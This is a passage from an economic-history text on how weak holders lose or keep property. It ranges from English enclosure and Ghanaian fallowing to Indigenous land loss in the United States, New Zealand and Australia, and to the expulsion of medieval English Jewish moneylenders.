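The economist Harold Demsetz offered a more favourable explanation of such changes in 1967. He argued that people create clearer property rights once the gains exceed the costs of defining and policing them. Hunters in Labrador, for example, had shared their hunting grounds until Europeans began buying beaver furs. Overhunting then caused greater losses, and families marked out territories of their own. On this account, English landowners enclosed the commons because higher grain prices had made sharing land too wasteful.

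Robert Allen tested whether the commons were wasteful, using 231 farms that Arthur Young visited between 1768 and 1770. He found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed parishes, and yields were lower in the enclosed ones. But rents were higher there, so Allen concluded that enclosure had mainly shifted income from farmers to landlords. In later work he estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by only 1.9 per cent.

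Deirdre McCloskey instead took the higher rents as a sign of higher productivity. If wages and prices stay the same, she reasoned, tenants will pay more only for land that produces more. Most contemporary reports suggested that rents had doubled. Land earned about 30 per cent of national income, so a doubling would imply a 30 per cent rise in productivity. But if landlords had been charging less than the land was worth and used enclosure to raise the rent, rents could have doubled without any rise in productivity.

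Heldring and colleagues point out that such comparisons are problematic because parishes chose whether to petition Parliament for an Act. Many that never petitioned had already fenced much of their land by private agreement, so they had less to gain. Heldring and colleagues therefore used differences in how often Parliament passed petitions from nearby parishes, which would have faced similar committees. Across 3,641 parishes, they estimate that an Act raised wheat yields by 45 per cent.

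That figure applies to parishes whose enclosure depended on how their MPs treated petitions. Heldring and colleagues estimate that the effect on an average parish was 75 to 78 per cent smaller, which makes it 10 or 11 per cent. They also found that rents on charity-owned plots rose by about 25 per cent, which implies a productivity gain of about 7.5 per cent by McCloskey's method. They prefer their yield estimates because the rent method relies heavily on assumptions, but the smaller numbers are probably a better guide to England as a whole.

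The same Acts made land ownership much more unequal. They raised the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to 1 when one person owns everything, by 0.22, compared with an average coefficient of 0.74. Demsetz's theory can explain why landowners wanted to divide the commons at that time, but not why they received nearly all the land. The landowners could have compensated the cottagers out of any extra wheat that enclosure produced, but they had no reason to offer this because they did not need the cottagers' consent.

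### Fallow fields in Ghana

Land can become scarcer without any change in the law. In Akwapim in southern Ghana, farmers get most of their land from their matrilineage, a group of relatives who trace descent through their mothers. Its leaders allocate plots according to need and influence. Custom protects growing crops so well that farmers almost never lose a plot while cultivating it, but they can lose one left fallow to recover its fertility. That risk mattered little when land was plentiful and few people wanted a resting field, but it has mattered a lot in recent decades.

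In *The Profits of Power*, Goldstein and Udry (2008) studied 240 married couples in four groups of villages, interviewing husbands and wives separately fifteen times over two years. About 18 per cent of the sample held a local office, such as head of a lineage or spokesman for a chief. Soil scientists recommend leaving land in this area fallow for six to eight years, but the median was four. Office holders left their plots fallow almost two years longer than other members of the same household.

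Wealth and farming skill probably don't explain why office holders leave land fallow longer. Goldstein and Udry found that wealth had almost no effect on fallow length. They also compared plots farmed by the same person and found that office holders rested plots from their own matrilineage over two years longer than their other plots. Skill would not produce this gap, because it applies to every plot, but local office could, because it helps mainly with land that the lineage allocates.

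Goldstein and Udry estimate that a male office holder had a 20 per cent chance each year of losing a fallow plot from his own matrilineage. For women without office, farming land from elsewhere, the risk was over 40 per cent. A farmer who is willing to take risks will wait another year only if

(1 − ω)π(τ + 1)/(1 + δ) > π(τ),

where ω is the yearly risk of losing the plot, δ is the farmer's discount rate, and π(τ) is the profit after τ years of fallow. The table uses a discount rate of 10 per cent, the low end of Goldstein and Udry's estimates.

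| Yearly risk of losing the plot | Chance of still having it after four years | Rise in profit that justifies one more year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 41% | 38% |
| 40% | 13% | 83% |

Farmers who feared losing their land replanted it too soon and exhausted the soil. Wives earned much less per hectare than their husbands, and shorter fallows accounted for the whole difference. Goldstein and Udry estimate that, if farmers in similar regions behaved the same way, the lost output was just under 1 per cent of Ghana's national income.

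Demsetz's theory implies that rights should become clearer once land is scarce enough to make these losses large. Goldstein and Udry do not assume that institutions adjust this way, and they suggest that people may value the old system because it gives land to those who need it. Rural West Africa has almost no landless class. But lineage leaders are presumably best placed to change the rules, and their own fields are relatively safe.

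### Who sells the land in a land rush

Food prices jumped in 2007 and 2008, and foreign investors began to acquire large areas of farmland in poorer countries. In *What Drives the Global "Land Rush"?*, Arezki, Deininger and Selod (2015) studied which countries' investors sought land in which other countries. Land suited to farming attracted investors, as expected, and countries where the existing users had weak rights attracted more interest. The quality of the business climate made no significant difference, although one would expect investors to prefer countries with reliable courts and secure property.

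An investor wants his own title to be secure, but the land may be cheaper if its previous users' rights were insecure. Governments that ignore customary claims may also be the most eager to offer land, so the result does not show that investors deliberately looked for defenceless people.

Many of the deals did not go as far as announced. Truthout's *Land Grab Update* notes that the Land Matrix, a project that tracks large land acquisitions, reported nearly 8 million hectares of farm deals in Mozambique in 2012 but later listed only 500,000 hectares of concluded ones. Local resistance also forced a Chinese rice company to scale back its planned 8,800-hectare plantation. Worldwide, the Land Matrix had recorded 1,865 deals since 2000 when Pedra and Kubitza (2022) reviewed them, but the yearly number had been falling since 2014.

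Carbon credits have since given investors a reason to want land that is no good for farming. A company can pay to plant or protect a forest and count the carbon it stores against its own emissions. Land Matrix (2025) recorded 217 land deals for this purpose. The 183 concluded deals cover about 8.8 million hectares, slightly more than the area of Austria. Carbon Market Watch's *Losing ground* (2026) describes a joint study with the Land Matrix of nearly 2,000 projects planned under the Paris Agreement's new carbon market. The researchers judged 426 of them to be at high risk of directly overlapping land to which local people have customary rights.

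Local people can also be the sellers when a project overlaps their land. Angel, Pérez Lara and colleagues (2026) found that carbon forestry projects in Colombia had spread across 26 million hectares, 92 per cent of which overlapped the territories of Indigenous, Afro-descendant and other local communities. Many of these communities hold collective titles under Colombian law, so developers have to negotiate with them. How much the communities gain depends on the contracts. Angel and colleagues found conflicts as well as participation.

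The demand for minerals raises the same problem. *The mineral rush* (2024), from the French agricultural research centre CIRAD, warns that new lithium, cobalt, nickel and copper mines are opening mainly in poorer countries, sometimes on land whose users nobody consulted. However, Down To Earth's *Nearly 60 per cent of customary lands in 64 countries* summarizes a 2026 assessment, led by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, in which mining accounted for only 8 per cent of the overlaps with customary territories under pressure, compared with 42 per cent for renewable energy and 18 per cent for oil and gas.

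### Oil under the Osage reservation

Sometimes the law protects the title, and people who want the property target its owner instead. In the 1870s the Osage, whom settlers had driven out of Kansas, bought a reservation in what is now Oklahoma, on rocky land that white farmers seemed unlikely to want. When Congress divided the surface among individual Osages in 1906, the tribe's negotiators insisted on keeping the minerals underneath as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the income from oil and gas. By the mid-1920s a headright paid about $13,000 a year.

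An Osage could not ordinarily sell a headright, but anyone could inherit one, including a white husband. The federal government also treated many Osages, especially those with no white ancestors, as incompetent to manage their money. County courts appointed guardians for them, usually local white lawyers and businessmen. Some guardians stole from their wards, and others sold them goods at inflated prices. A government study estimated that guardians had taken at least $8 million by 1925.

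Other people turned to murder. Officials counted about two dozen suspicious deaths in the early 1920s, and the journalist David Grann argues in *Killers of the Flower Moon* that there were many more. William Hale, a wealthy rancher, arranged the murders of several relatives of Mollie Burkhart, his nephew's wife, so that their headrights would pass to her. Local officials did little, so the tribe asked Washington for help and paid much of the cost of the federal investigation. In 1929, a jury convicted Hale of one of the murders.

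In 1925 Congress barred people without Indian ancestry from inheriting headrights from Osages of half or more Indian ancestry. It also barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting the victim's estate. The Osage later sued the federal government for mismanaging the tribe's oil income, and in 2011 the government agreed to pay $380 million.

The power view explains the guardians and the failure of the local police, but it has more trouble explaining who kept the oil. The 1906 law gave the tribe the minerals for only twenty-five years, after which they were to pass to the owners of the surface. By 1921 many of those owners were white and could vote. Congress nevertheless extended the tribe's ownership that year, in the middle of the boom, and eventually made it permanent. Conscience may not have been the reason, since oil companies had to pay royalties to somebody and may have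 found one landlord convenient. Even so, the tribe kept title to a very valuable asset that its more powerful neighbours wanted.

### A forced sale at a fair price

In the United States, the government can force an owner to sell land for public use, a power called eminent domain. The Constitution requires "just compensation", which courts usually take to mean market value. Suppose a house would sell for $200,000, but the family who live there would not leave for less than $250,000, and the land is worth $350,000 to a redeveloper. In a voluntary sale, the price would be between $250,000 and $350,000. A forced sale at $200,000 leaves the family $50,000 worse off by their own reckoning, and the redeveloper gets the whole increase in the land's value.

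Poor owners may not even get the market price. Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, studied three urban renewal projects in Chicago between 1962 and 1970. She estimated the market value of 773 parcels from sales in similar neighbourhoods and compared it with what the city paid. The owner of a $7,000 parcel received about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 parcel received roughly its value, and the owner of a $40,000 parcel might receive two or three times its value.

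Munch attributes the pattern to the cost of going to court. Even a small case takes a lawyer some minimum amount of time. If that time costs $2,000, the owner of a $7,000 parcel gains nothing by rejecting an offer of $5,000. The city could spread its legal costs by combining similar cheap parcels in one case, but their owners would have found it hard to organize and share a lawyer. Owners of expensive parcels could afford better lawyers than the city's. Both groups of owners had the same legal right to compensation, but the value of that right depended on how much they could spend to enforce it.

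Munch admits that errors in her estimates of market value could have biased the results in a direction she could not determine. Yun-chien Chang later studied settlements in New York City from 1990 to 2002 and found payments well above and well below estimated market value. Garnett argues in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain* that scholars have exaggerated undercompensation by looking only at what the Constitution requires. Governments also pay relocation costs, and they sometimes avoid property that people are especially attached to. In the 1950s, for example, planners apparently rerouted Chicago's freeways around Catholic churches. That supports Garnett's point, but Chicago's Catholics were also a large and well-organized group of voters.

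### When a higher price made a title safer

The best-known modern dispute over eminent domain ended with more protection for homeowners. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take private homes for a commercial redevelopment. McDonald (2020) explains in *What is Public Use* that the case depended on what counts as public use, which most writers on eminent domain had taken for granted. The homeowners lost, but more than forty states then passed laws to restrict such takings, though many left large loopholes. Urban renewal had displaced far more people, a large share of them Black, without a comparable reaction. The difference fits the general-rule argument, since millions of homeowners could imagine themselves in Susette Kelo's place.

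A rise in value can also give weak owners leverage. Alaska Natives had claimed most of Alaska for decades, with little success. In 1968 oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay and needed to build a pipeline across disputed land. The claims could now delay a project worth billions of dollars. In 1971 Congress gave the Natives $962.5 million and title to about 44 million acres in exchange for their claims to the rest of Alaska.

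In Ghana, farmers fallowed rented or sharecropped plots almost eight months longer than plots borrowed from people outside their close family. Goldstein and Udry link this to farmers' belief that a commercial deal helped them reclaim a plot after resting it. Several African governments have passed laws that recognize customary and collective land rights, according to IISD's *Without Land Justice and Social Equity, Carbon Markets Will Fail*. If these laws require developers to get landholders' consent, a higher carbon price could benefit people who would otherwise have lost their land. But the laws do not yet govern every carbon project, and IISD is still urging governments to write these protections into their carbon market policies.

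## Colonized peoples: purchase, treaty or seizure

Congress followed a long American practice when it paid Alaska Natives for their claims in 1971. The United States had paid some $800 million for Indian lands by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. Britain, by contrast, paid almost nothing for Australia. Historians and economists disagree about why colonizers bought land in some places and seized it in others, and about how much a purchase was worth to sellers who could not safely refuse.

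### When war costs more than the land

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, applied the economics of lawsuits to the American frontier. People in a legal dispute often settle because a trial would cost them both money, and a war costs far more. Settlers and tribes therefore both had reason to prefer a sale, at a price that depended on what each expected to happen if they fought.

Suppose a valley is worth 100 both to settlers and to the tribe that lives there. Both sides think the settlers would have an 80% chance of winning a war over it. The war would cost the settlers 15 and the tribe 10. The settlers can expect 80 − 15 = 65 from fighting, so they would rather pay up to 35 for the valley than fight. The tribe can expect 20 − 10 = 10, so it would do better to sell for anything above 10.

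| Situation | Least the tribe will accept | Most the settlers will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides give the settlers an 80% chance of winning | 10 | 35 | Sale |
| Both sides give the settlers a 95% chance | Nothing | 20 | Sale at a lower price |
| The settlers think their chance is 80%, the tribe thinks it is 60% | 30 | 35 | Sale |
| The same disagreement, but taxpayers bear the settlers' costs | 30 | 20 | War |

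Stronger settlers pay less for land, but they still prefer buying it to seizing it. War breaks out when settlers and colonized peoples disagree about who would win and the losses they expect from fighting are too small to make them cautious.

Anderson and McChesney thought a standing army had made it too easy for settlers to seize Indian land. Early settlers had to fight for a tribe's land themselves or rely on a local militia. Later they could ask Washington to send professional soldiers, whose careers depended on having wars to fight. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* quotes General Sherman complaining in 1866 that he could not see how to find a decent excuse for an Indian war. Buying land also became harder as the frontier moved west. Eastern tribes mostly farmed land that their neighbours recognized as theirs, whereas the Plains tribes followed bison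 herds over land that several tribes might claim, so a buyer could not be sure whom to pay.

The historical record broadly fits. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a summary in which treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and treaties then ceased. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, reports that Anderson estimated in a later book that the Mexican War of the 1840s added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25.

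These estimates cannot isolate the effect of the army. The Mexican War also brought the United States a vast territory whose tribes it had never dealt with, and a gold rush followed. Native strength was also one reason for having an army. *A Thousand Slain* (Windisch 2018) argues that Americans stopped seeing a standing army as a threat to liberty only after a Native alliance destroyed General Arthur St. Clair's force in 1791. Treaty-making ended in 1871 partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate could vote on. Officials kept negotiating land deals under another name, with both houses approving them.

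A count of treaties also lumps free sales together with surrenders. In 1795 the tribes of the Ohio country signed away most of what is now Ohio, a year after the army had beaten them at Fallen Timbers.

### Selling to the only buyer

Threats can lower the price of land even if nobody carries them out. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades sees a range of methods between raiding and trading rather than a sharp division, and he argues that the United States combined them to get land as cheaply as possible. One method was the legal rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), where the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire Indian land, by purchase or just war. Settlers and land companies could not bid for the land, so tribes had only one possible buyer.

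The government could also make the land less useful to its owners before making an offer. Frontier settlers spread smallpox, cleared forests and killed the game that tribes lived on. Kades compares the outcome to eminent domain, because tribes received roughly what the land was worth for hunting and light farming, while the settlers kept the gain from turning it into farms.

*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo 2020) models such coercion formally. The settlers choose how much violence to use, the tribe decides how hard to resist, and then the settlers make an offer. Violence benefits the settlers because it reduces the offer the tribe will accept, even if there is no war. Activists who make it easier for the tribe to resist reduce the violence and raise the price. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis on American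 Indian treaties, also concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less. Sales made under such a threat were takings even if the government paid in full.

In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000, or about six cents an acre. According to the Independent Institute, the government then failed to pay what it had promised. Settlers moved in, the crops failed, and in 1862 the Santee went to war to get the land back.

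Later claims raised the price the United States paid for some of this land. According to Process, a history blog, Robert Lee used the records of these claims to estimate that the United States spent $2.6 billion on Native title within the Louisiana Purchase, a territory for which it had paid France $15 million. But most of the original owners died long before their descendants won compensation.

### Why Britain signed a treaty in New Zealand

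The legal historian Stuart Banner compared colonies around the Pacific in *Possessing the Pacific* (2007). In 1840 British officials signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs. It guaranteed them their land for as long as they wished to keep it, and gave the Crown the first right to buy. In Australia, Britain had recognized no Aboriginal title since founding its first colony there in 1788.

Banner gives several reasons for the difference. The British thought that people who farmed land owned it, and they could see that Māori farmed. The British did not recognize Aboriginal land management as farming. Sir Joseph Banks, who had sailed to Australia with Captain Cook, told a parliamentary committee in 1785 that there was no prospect of buying land there, because the British had nothing the inhabitants would take. Māori, by contrast, were already selling land to Europeans when the Crown arrived,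 and those buyers wanted the law to recognize that the sellers had owned it.

Māori were also much harder to fight, because they had muskets and in 1840 outnumbered the settlers by perhaps forty to one. They both farmed and were strong, so we cannot tell from the comparison which mattered more, but later events support the power view. Settlers outnumbered Māori by about 1858, war over land began in 1860, and from 1863 the government confiscated more than three million acres. After 1865 a new court turned tribal ownership into individual shares, which were easier to buy, and Māori lost more land through sales than through confiscation. They still own about 5 per cent of the country.

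What newcomers wanted may also matter. *Variation in the quality of market relations between Europeans and natives* (2014), a draft chapter on early colonial encounters, proposes that Europeans traded on more equal terms when they wanted goods that took local skill to obtain, such as wild animals. Sheep farmers needed native people's grassland but not their skills, unlike fur traders, who relied on native hunters. This is a version of the profit view, and it fits Australia, where wool became the main export.

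Once settlers held land under the Crown, they also had a reason to oppose Aboriginal title, because it threatened the security of their own property. In 1835 John Batman claimed to have bought about 600,000 acres near what is now Melbourne from its Aboriginal owners. The governor declared the purchase void. If Aboriginal people could sell land to Batman, the Crown might never have owned the land it had granted to other settlers.

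### The Cherokee win their case

Banner's earlier book, *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), argues that Americans took land through law as well as force, and that the law changed as their power grew. English colonists had usually treated Indians as owners. By the 1820s, American lawyers held that Indians had only a right to occupy land that ultimately belonged to someone else. Indians still sold land in the same form as before, but Americans now decided what rights the sellers held and what would happen if they refused to sell. Singer's *Indian Title* compares two Supreme Court opinions. In 1835 the Court said the Indian right of occupancy was as sacred as full ownership by whites. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955) it said that such a title was "not a property right" unless Congress had recognized it, and let the government sell timber from Tlingit land in Alaska without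 paying for it.

The Cherokee had a stronger title than most, because treaties with the United States guaranteed their land. They farmed and in 1827 adopted a written constitution. Prospectors then found gold on their land in Georgia. The state extended its laws over the Cherokee, planned to distribute their land to white Georgians by lottery, and imprisoned a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for living on Cherokee land without a state licence.

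In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The state ignored the ruling, held its lottery and kept Worcester in prison until the following January. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee to move west, did nothing to stop it. The Court could not protect the Cherokee because it needed Jackson's help to enforce its judgment.

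Moral objections had some political force. Northern churches campaigned against removal, and the Indian Removal Act of 1830 passed the House by only 102 votes to 97. Even Jackson's government wanted a signed treaty before it moved the Cherokee. In 1835 a small group without authority from the Cherokee government sold the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Principal Chief John Ross sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 people, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the way west. A count of treaties and battles would miss this coercion, because it would record only one treaty and no battles.

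### Was removal a mistake?

Assadi argues that removal was irrational for the United States even apart from morality. Thomas Jefferson had wanted tribes to take up modern farming, which would let them live on much less land and give up the rest. Assadi says this policy was working with the Cherokee until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism and partly because the government could not keep whites off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made the later wars worse.

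Jefferson's policy was less generous than this makes it sound. In his interview with Filan, Assadi himself calls it a "semi-coerced sale". Jefferson wrote in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Indians go into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay what they owed. His administration had also promised Georgia in 1802 to buy out the Indians within the state's borders. Governments had begun losing control of settlers before Jackson. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how George Washington sent troops in the 1780s to evict settlers from treaty land, without success.

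Assadi is right that removal was expensive. The Seminole of Florida resisted it for seven years, in a war that cost the United States at least $30 million and killed about 1,500 of its soldiers. It is less clear that removal ended trust in American offers, since western tribes kept signing treaties. The Santee sold their land thirteen years after the Cherokee left, and the failure to pay for it helped drive them to war.

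A policy can also be irrational for a country but profitable for the people who push for it. Georgians got Cherokee farms, while taxpayers across the country paid for the soldiers who expelled the Cherokee. The historian Claudio Saunt shows in *Unworthy Republic* (2020) that New York and Boston investors financed speculation in land taken from southern tribes, much of which became cotton plantations worked by slaves. These investors evidently did not think that taking land from Indians had made American property unsafe.

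### What was left

Reformers in the 1880s believed private farms would make Indians prosperous and equal citizens. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and sell the "surplus" to settlers. The plots were supposed to be safe from sale for twenty-five years, but Congress shortened that period for owners whom officials judged competent, and many lost their land to buyers or tax collectors. Ownership of the plots that Indians kept was split among more heirs in each generation, a problem that later led to *Hodel v. Irving*. Tribal landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

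Some opponents in Congress had warned that the benefits to Indians were a pretext for getting their land. The economic historian Leonard Carlson found that the government tended to divide reservations earlier where settlers wanted the land more, which is hard to explain if officials were mainly trying to help. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty that required three quarters of adult Kiowa and Comanche men to approve any sale of their land.

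In *Science* in 2021, Justin Farrell and colleagues measured how much land tribes in the United States had lost by comparing their historical territories with their present lands. The loss was 93.9 per cent if each piece of land is counted once, and 98.9 per cent if it is counted once for every tribe that had used it. About 42 per cent of the tribes had no recognized land at all, and those that did had on average 2.6 per cent of their former area. The tribes' present lands are hotter and drier than their historical territories, and less likely to lie over valuable oil and gas. Some of these differences follow from moving people west, but they also fit the view that weak property holders keep the land that stronger groups do not want. The Osage are unusual in having kept their oil.

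These figures are hard to reconcile with Assadi's broader claim that conquerors rarely take everything, at least where settlers came to farm. His best examples come from elsewhere. Members of the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. As Assadi says, the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to govern. Conquerors who live on taxes need subjects and local rulers, but settlers who want to farm the land themselves may need neither.

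Settlers' titles meanwhile stayed secure. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) argues that the usual account of American growth credits private property rights and abundant land but largely leaves out how Indigenous nations lost that land. If taking land from Indians had endangered everyone's property, the danger should have become apparent within a century.

### Tasmania

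Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a profitable total expropriation. He says the islanders had lost most of their technology over some 10,000 years of isolation and had no leaders Europeans could negotiate with. Colonists killed most of them and exiled the rest to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

The Tasmanians were exiled to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. In the interview, Assadi mistakenly names Baffin Island, which is in Canada. Archaeologists dispute how much technology the Tasmanians had lost. They did not die out. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, as Assadi acknowledges, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island in 1834.

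Negotiation was also possible in Tasmania. Fighting became intense in the 1820s as sheep farms spread across the best hunting grounds, and Aboriginal fighters killed about 200 colonists. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive Aboriginal people out, but they captured only two. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, had more success with persuasion. He travelled with Aboriginal companions and talked most of the survivors into leaving. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they accepted a deal, expecting protection and an eventual return home. In 1846 exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had "freely" given up their country to Arthur after defending themselves. About 200 people had gone to the island, and only 47 were still alive when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

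Arthur later called it a fatal error that the colony had not made a treaty at the start, and urged London to make treaties in future colonies. If he was right, even this expropriation left the colonists worse off than a purchase would have. Still, the wool growers kept the land. Britain broke Robinson's promises without penalty because the exiles could no longer fight, a clear example of the commitment problem.

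### When rights came back

In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia ruled that the Meriam people of the Torres Strait owned their islands under their own law, and that British annexation had not ended their title. The ruling is some of the best evidence for the conscience view. The Meriam could not have forced it, and the judges rejected the old doctrine partly because it rested on racial discrimination. But they also held that native title had ended wherever the Crown had validly granted ownership to someone else, so the ruling did not threaten homeowners in cities like Sydney.

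Courts and governments have since recognized native title over roughly two fifths of Australia, mostly in dry and thinly settled regions. In many of these areas the holders share the land with cattle stations. Mining companies usually have to negotiate with the holders, who cannot veto a mine. The people who lost the most fertile land have often recovered the least, because claimants must show an unbroken connection with traditional law, and settlement disrupted that connection most on the best land. Native title has nevertheless become more expensive for governments. In 2025, in a case about land used for a bauxite mine, the High Court held that the federal government had to pay just compensation for native title it had extinguished in the Northern Territory.

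New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 and ten years later allowed it to investigate breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi dating back to 1840. Māori tribes have since received apologies, government land and more than NZ$2 billion, a small fraction of what they lost. After the Tribunal recommended in 1992 that the government acquire some private farmland and return it, Parliament barred the Tribunal from making most such recommendations. Māori now have votes and seats in Parliament, so the settlements reflect their power as well as the government's sense of moral obligation. In 2025 Parliament voted down a bill to redefine the treaty's principles but made it harder for Māori to prove customary title to the coast.

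In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) reservation, which includes most of Tulsa. Lower courts applied the reasoning to the Cherokee and other nations, and much of eastern Oklahoma became Indian country for purposes of criminal law. The decision determined who could prosecute crimes and left land ownership unchanged. In 2022, the Court narrowed the ruling's effect by letting Oklahoma prosecute non-Indians who harm Indians on reservations. In 2025, the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that a Muscogee citizen who lived and worked on the reservation still owed state income tax.

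In all three countries, governments and courts mostly protected current private owners and charged taxpayers for whatever the old owners got back. But claims that threatened current owners have sometimes brought tribes a better deal. In the 1970s the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot claimed almost two thirds of Maine, arguing that Congress had never approved the sale of their land. The claim made it hard for towns to sell bonds. In 1980 Congress ended the dispute by paying the tribes $81.5 million, most of it to buy land from willing sellers.

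A case in British Columbia is a harder test. The colony stopped signing treaties in the 1850s, so most of the province's First Nations never sold their land. In August 2025 a trial court declared that the Cowichan Tribes held Aboriginal title to part of Richmond, a suburb of Vancouver, including land where private owners have homes and businesses. The Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel those owners' titles, but the ruling left unclear how both titles could coexist. Governments appealed. If higher courts uphold the ruling and the Cowichan gain control of valuable land that others now own, it will be strong evidence that the law can protect a weak holder even when current owners lose something substantial.

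## Expropriated minorities, and whether other owners took fright

If usefulness protects weak owners, it should protect minorities whose skills the majority lacks. Settlers could farm a valley without the people they had taken it from, but a ruler who expels moneylenders or traders may find that much of their property's value left with them. Taking from these minorities should also alarm other people more than a frontier war does, because the minorities own shops, shares and houses much as everyone else does.

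### The king's moneylenders

Jews settled in England after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The Church forbade Christians to charge interest, and English rulers kept Jews out of almost every other trade, so by 1200 Jews did most of the country's open moneylending. They numbered perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 in a population of four million. Jurists held that everything Jews owned belonged to the king.

For a long time kings protected Jewish moneylenders. In 1190 a mob massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of debts. Richard I was angry about the lost revenue as well as the insult to his authority. From 1194 officials recorded every Jewish loan, kept copies in locked chests and helped lenders to collect. The Exchequer of the Jewry ran this system. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama 2010) describes it as a partial answer to a commitment problem, because it gave the king a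 stake in the lenders' prosperity. The locked chests protected the lenders' claims from mobs, but the king could also use the records to see exactly how much he could take.

In *Confiscation by the Ruler*, Barzel (1992) works out when a king would keep such a promise. If the king seized the loans, he could collect what borrowers owed, but he could not keep lending at interest without breaking the Church's rule. If he left the loans alone, he could tax the lenders, who commonly charged 43 per cent a year. The table uses invented figures to show the choice for a king whose Jewish subjects have lent £10,000.

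| Situation | Yearly tax from lending | Yearly value to the king of £10,000 in hand | Better for the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | £2,000 | £1,000 | Tax |
| War makes ready money more valuable | £2,000 | £2,500 | Seize |
| Rival lenders cut the profits he can tax | £800 | £1,000 | Seize |

Jews who became Christians lost the right to charge interest, and the king then confiscated their property. The confiscations are easier to explain by the king's desire to protect a source of income than by religious hatred alone.

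Both changes in the table happened in the thirteenth century. In the 1230s Henry III usually asked the Jews for about £3,000 at a time and gave them several years to pay. Then he fought expensive wars while Parliament refused him new taxes. He demanded £13,333 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244, which Koyama regards as expropriation. Henry also forbade Jews to leave the country, so they could not limit his demands by threatening to leave. Meanwhile Italian bankers, whose loans the Crown apparently did not tax, had begun lending in England. Barzel thinks this competition made confiscation worthwhile. Koyama doubts that the Italians directly replaced Jewish lenders, because they lent mainly to a small elite, and thinks the king's shortage of cash mattered more. Barzel admits that the evidence is "rather spotty" and could not test whether the king seized more when he needed money more. By the 1270s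 the Jewish community was too poor to pay the Crown much.

### Sold to Parliament

Jewish lenders who needed cash for the king's levies sold their claims cheaply to courtiers, who were far quicker to take a debtor's land. Knights who lost their estates this way wanted Jewish lending to stop, and they could bargain with the king through Parliament. In 1275 Edward I agreed to ban it in return for a tax on wool exports. But many Jews had no other way to earn a living, and Edward did not enforce the ban strictly.

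In 1290 Edward I was deep in debt and asked Parliament for money. It granted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received, and one condition was a permanent end to Jewish lending. Edward had often broken his word, and Koyama argues that he expelled the Jews because only that would convince Parliament he would not revive their lending and tax it again. He gained little from their property itself, since he never collected most of the £20,000 that borrowers still owed them.

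Edward had an encompassing interest in the Jews, as Olson's secure ruler has in his taxpayers, but Parliament offered him more to expel them than he could expect to get from them. Being useful to a ruler therefore protects an owner only while that usefulness is worth more to the ruler than what the owner's enemies can offer.

Henry's levies hurt Christian landowners, but the landowners asked the king to remove the Jews rather than defend the Jews' property to protect their own. Their position probably improved, because Edward now depended on taxes that Parliament had to approve.

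People who resembled the victims more closely had more reason to worry. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin 2015) reports that rulers across western Europe repeatedly ordered the expulsion of foreign moneylenders from the mid-thirteenth century, and that most of these lenders were Christians from northern Italy. Edward seized the assets of his Italian bankers, the Riccardi, in 1294. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama 2019) describes how soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of 22 July 1306. The following year the French king arrested the Templars, a Christian order that also lent money. Other lenders were evidently not safe after a ruler had taken from one group, but the danger did not spread to landowners in general.

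### A trade that Hindus could not copy

Muslim merchants in India's medieval ports were also a rich minority that Hindu rulers could have attacked, but in many ports they lived in peace for centuries. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, explains this with a model in which a strong local can trade with an outsider, attack him, or drive him away. If the two sell the same thing, an attack brings loot and removes a competitor. If the outsider provides something that locals need and can't provide themselves, driving him away makes the locals poorer.

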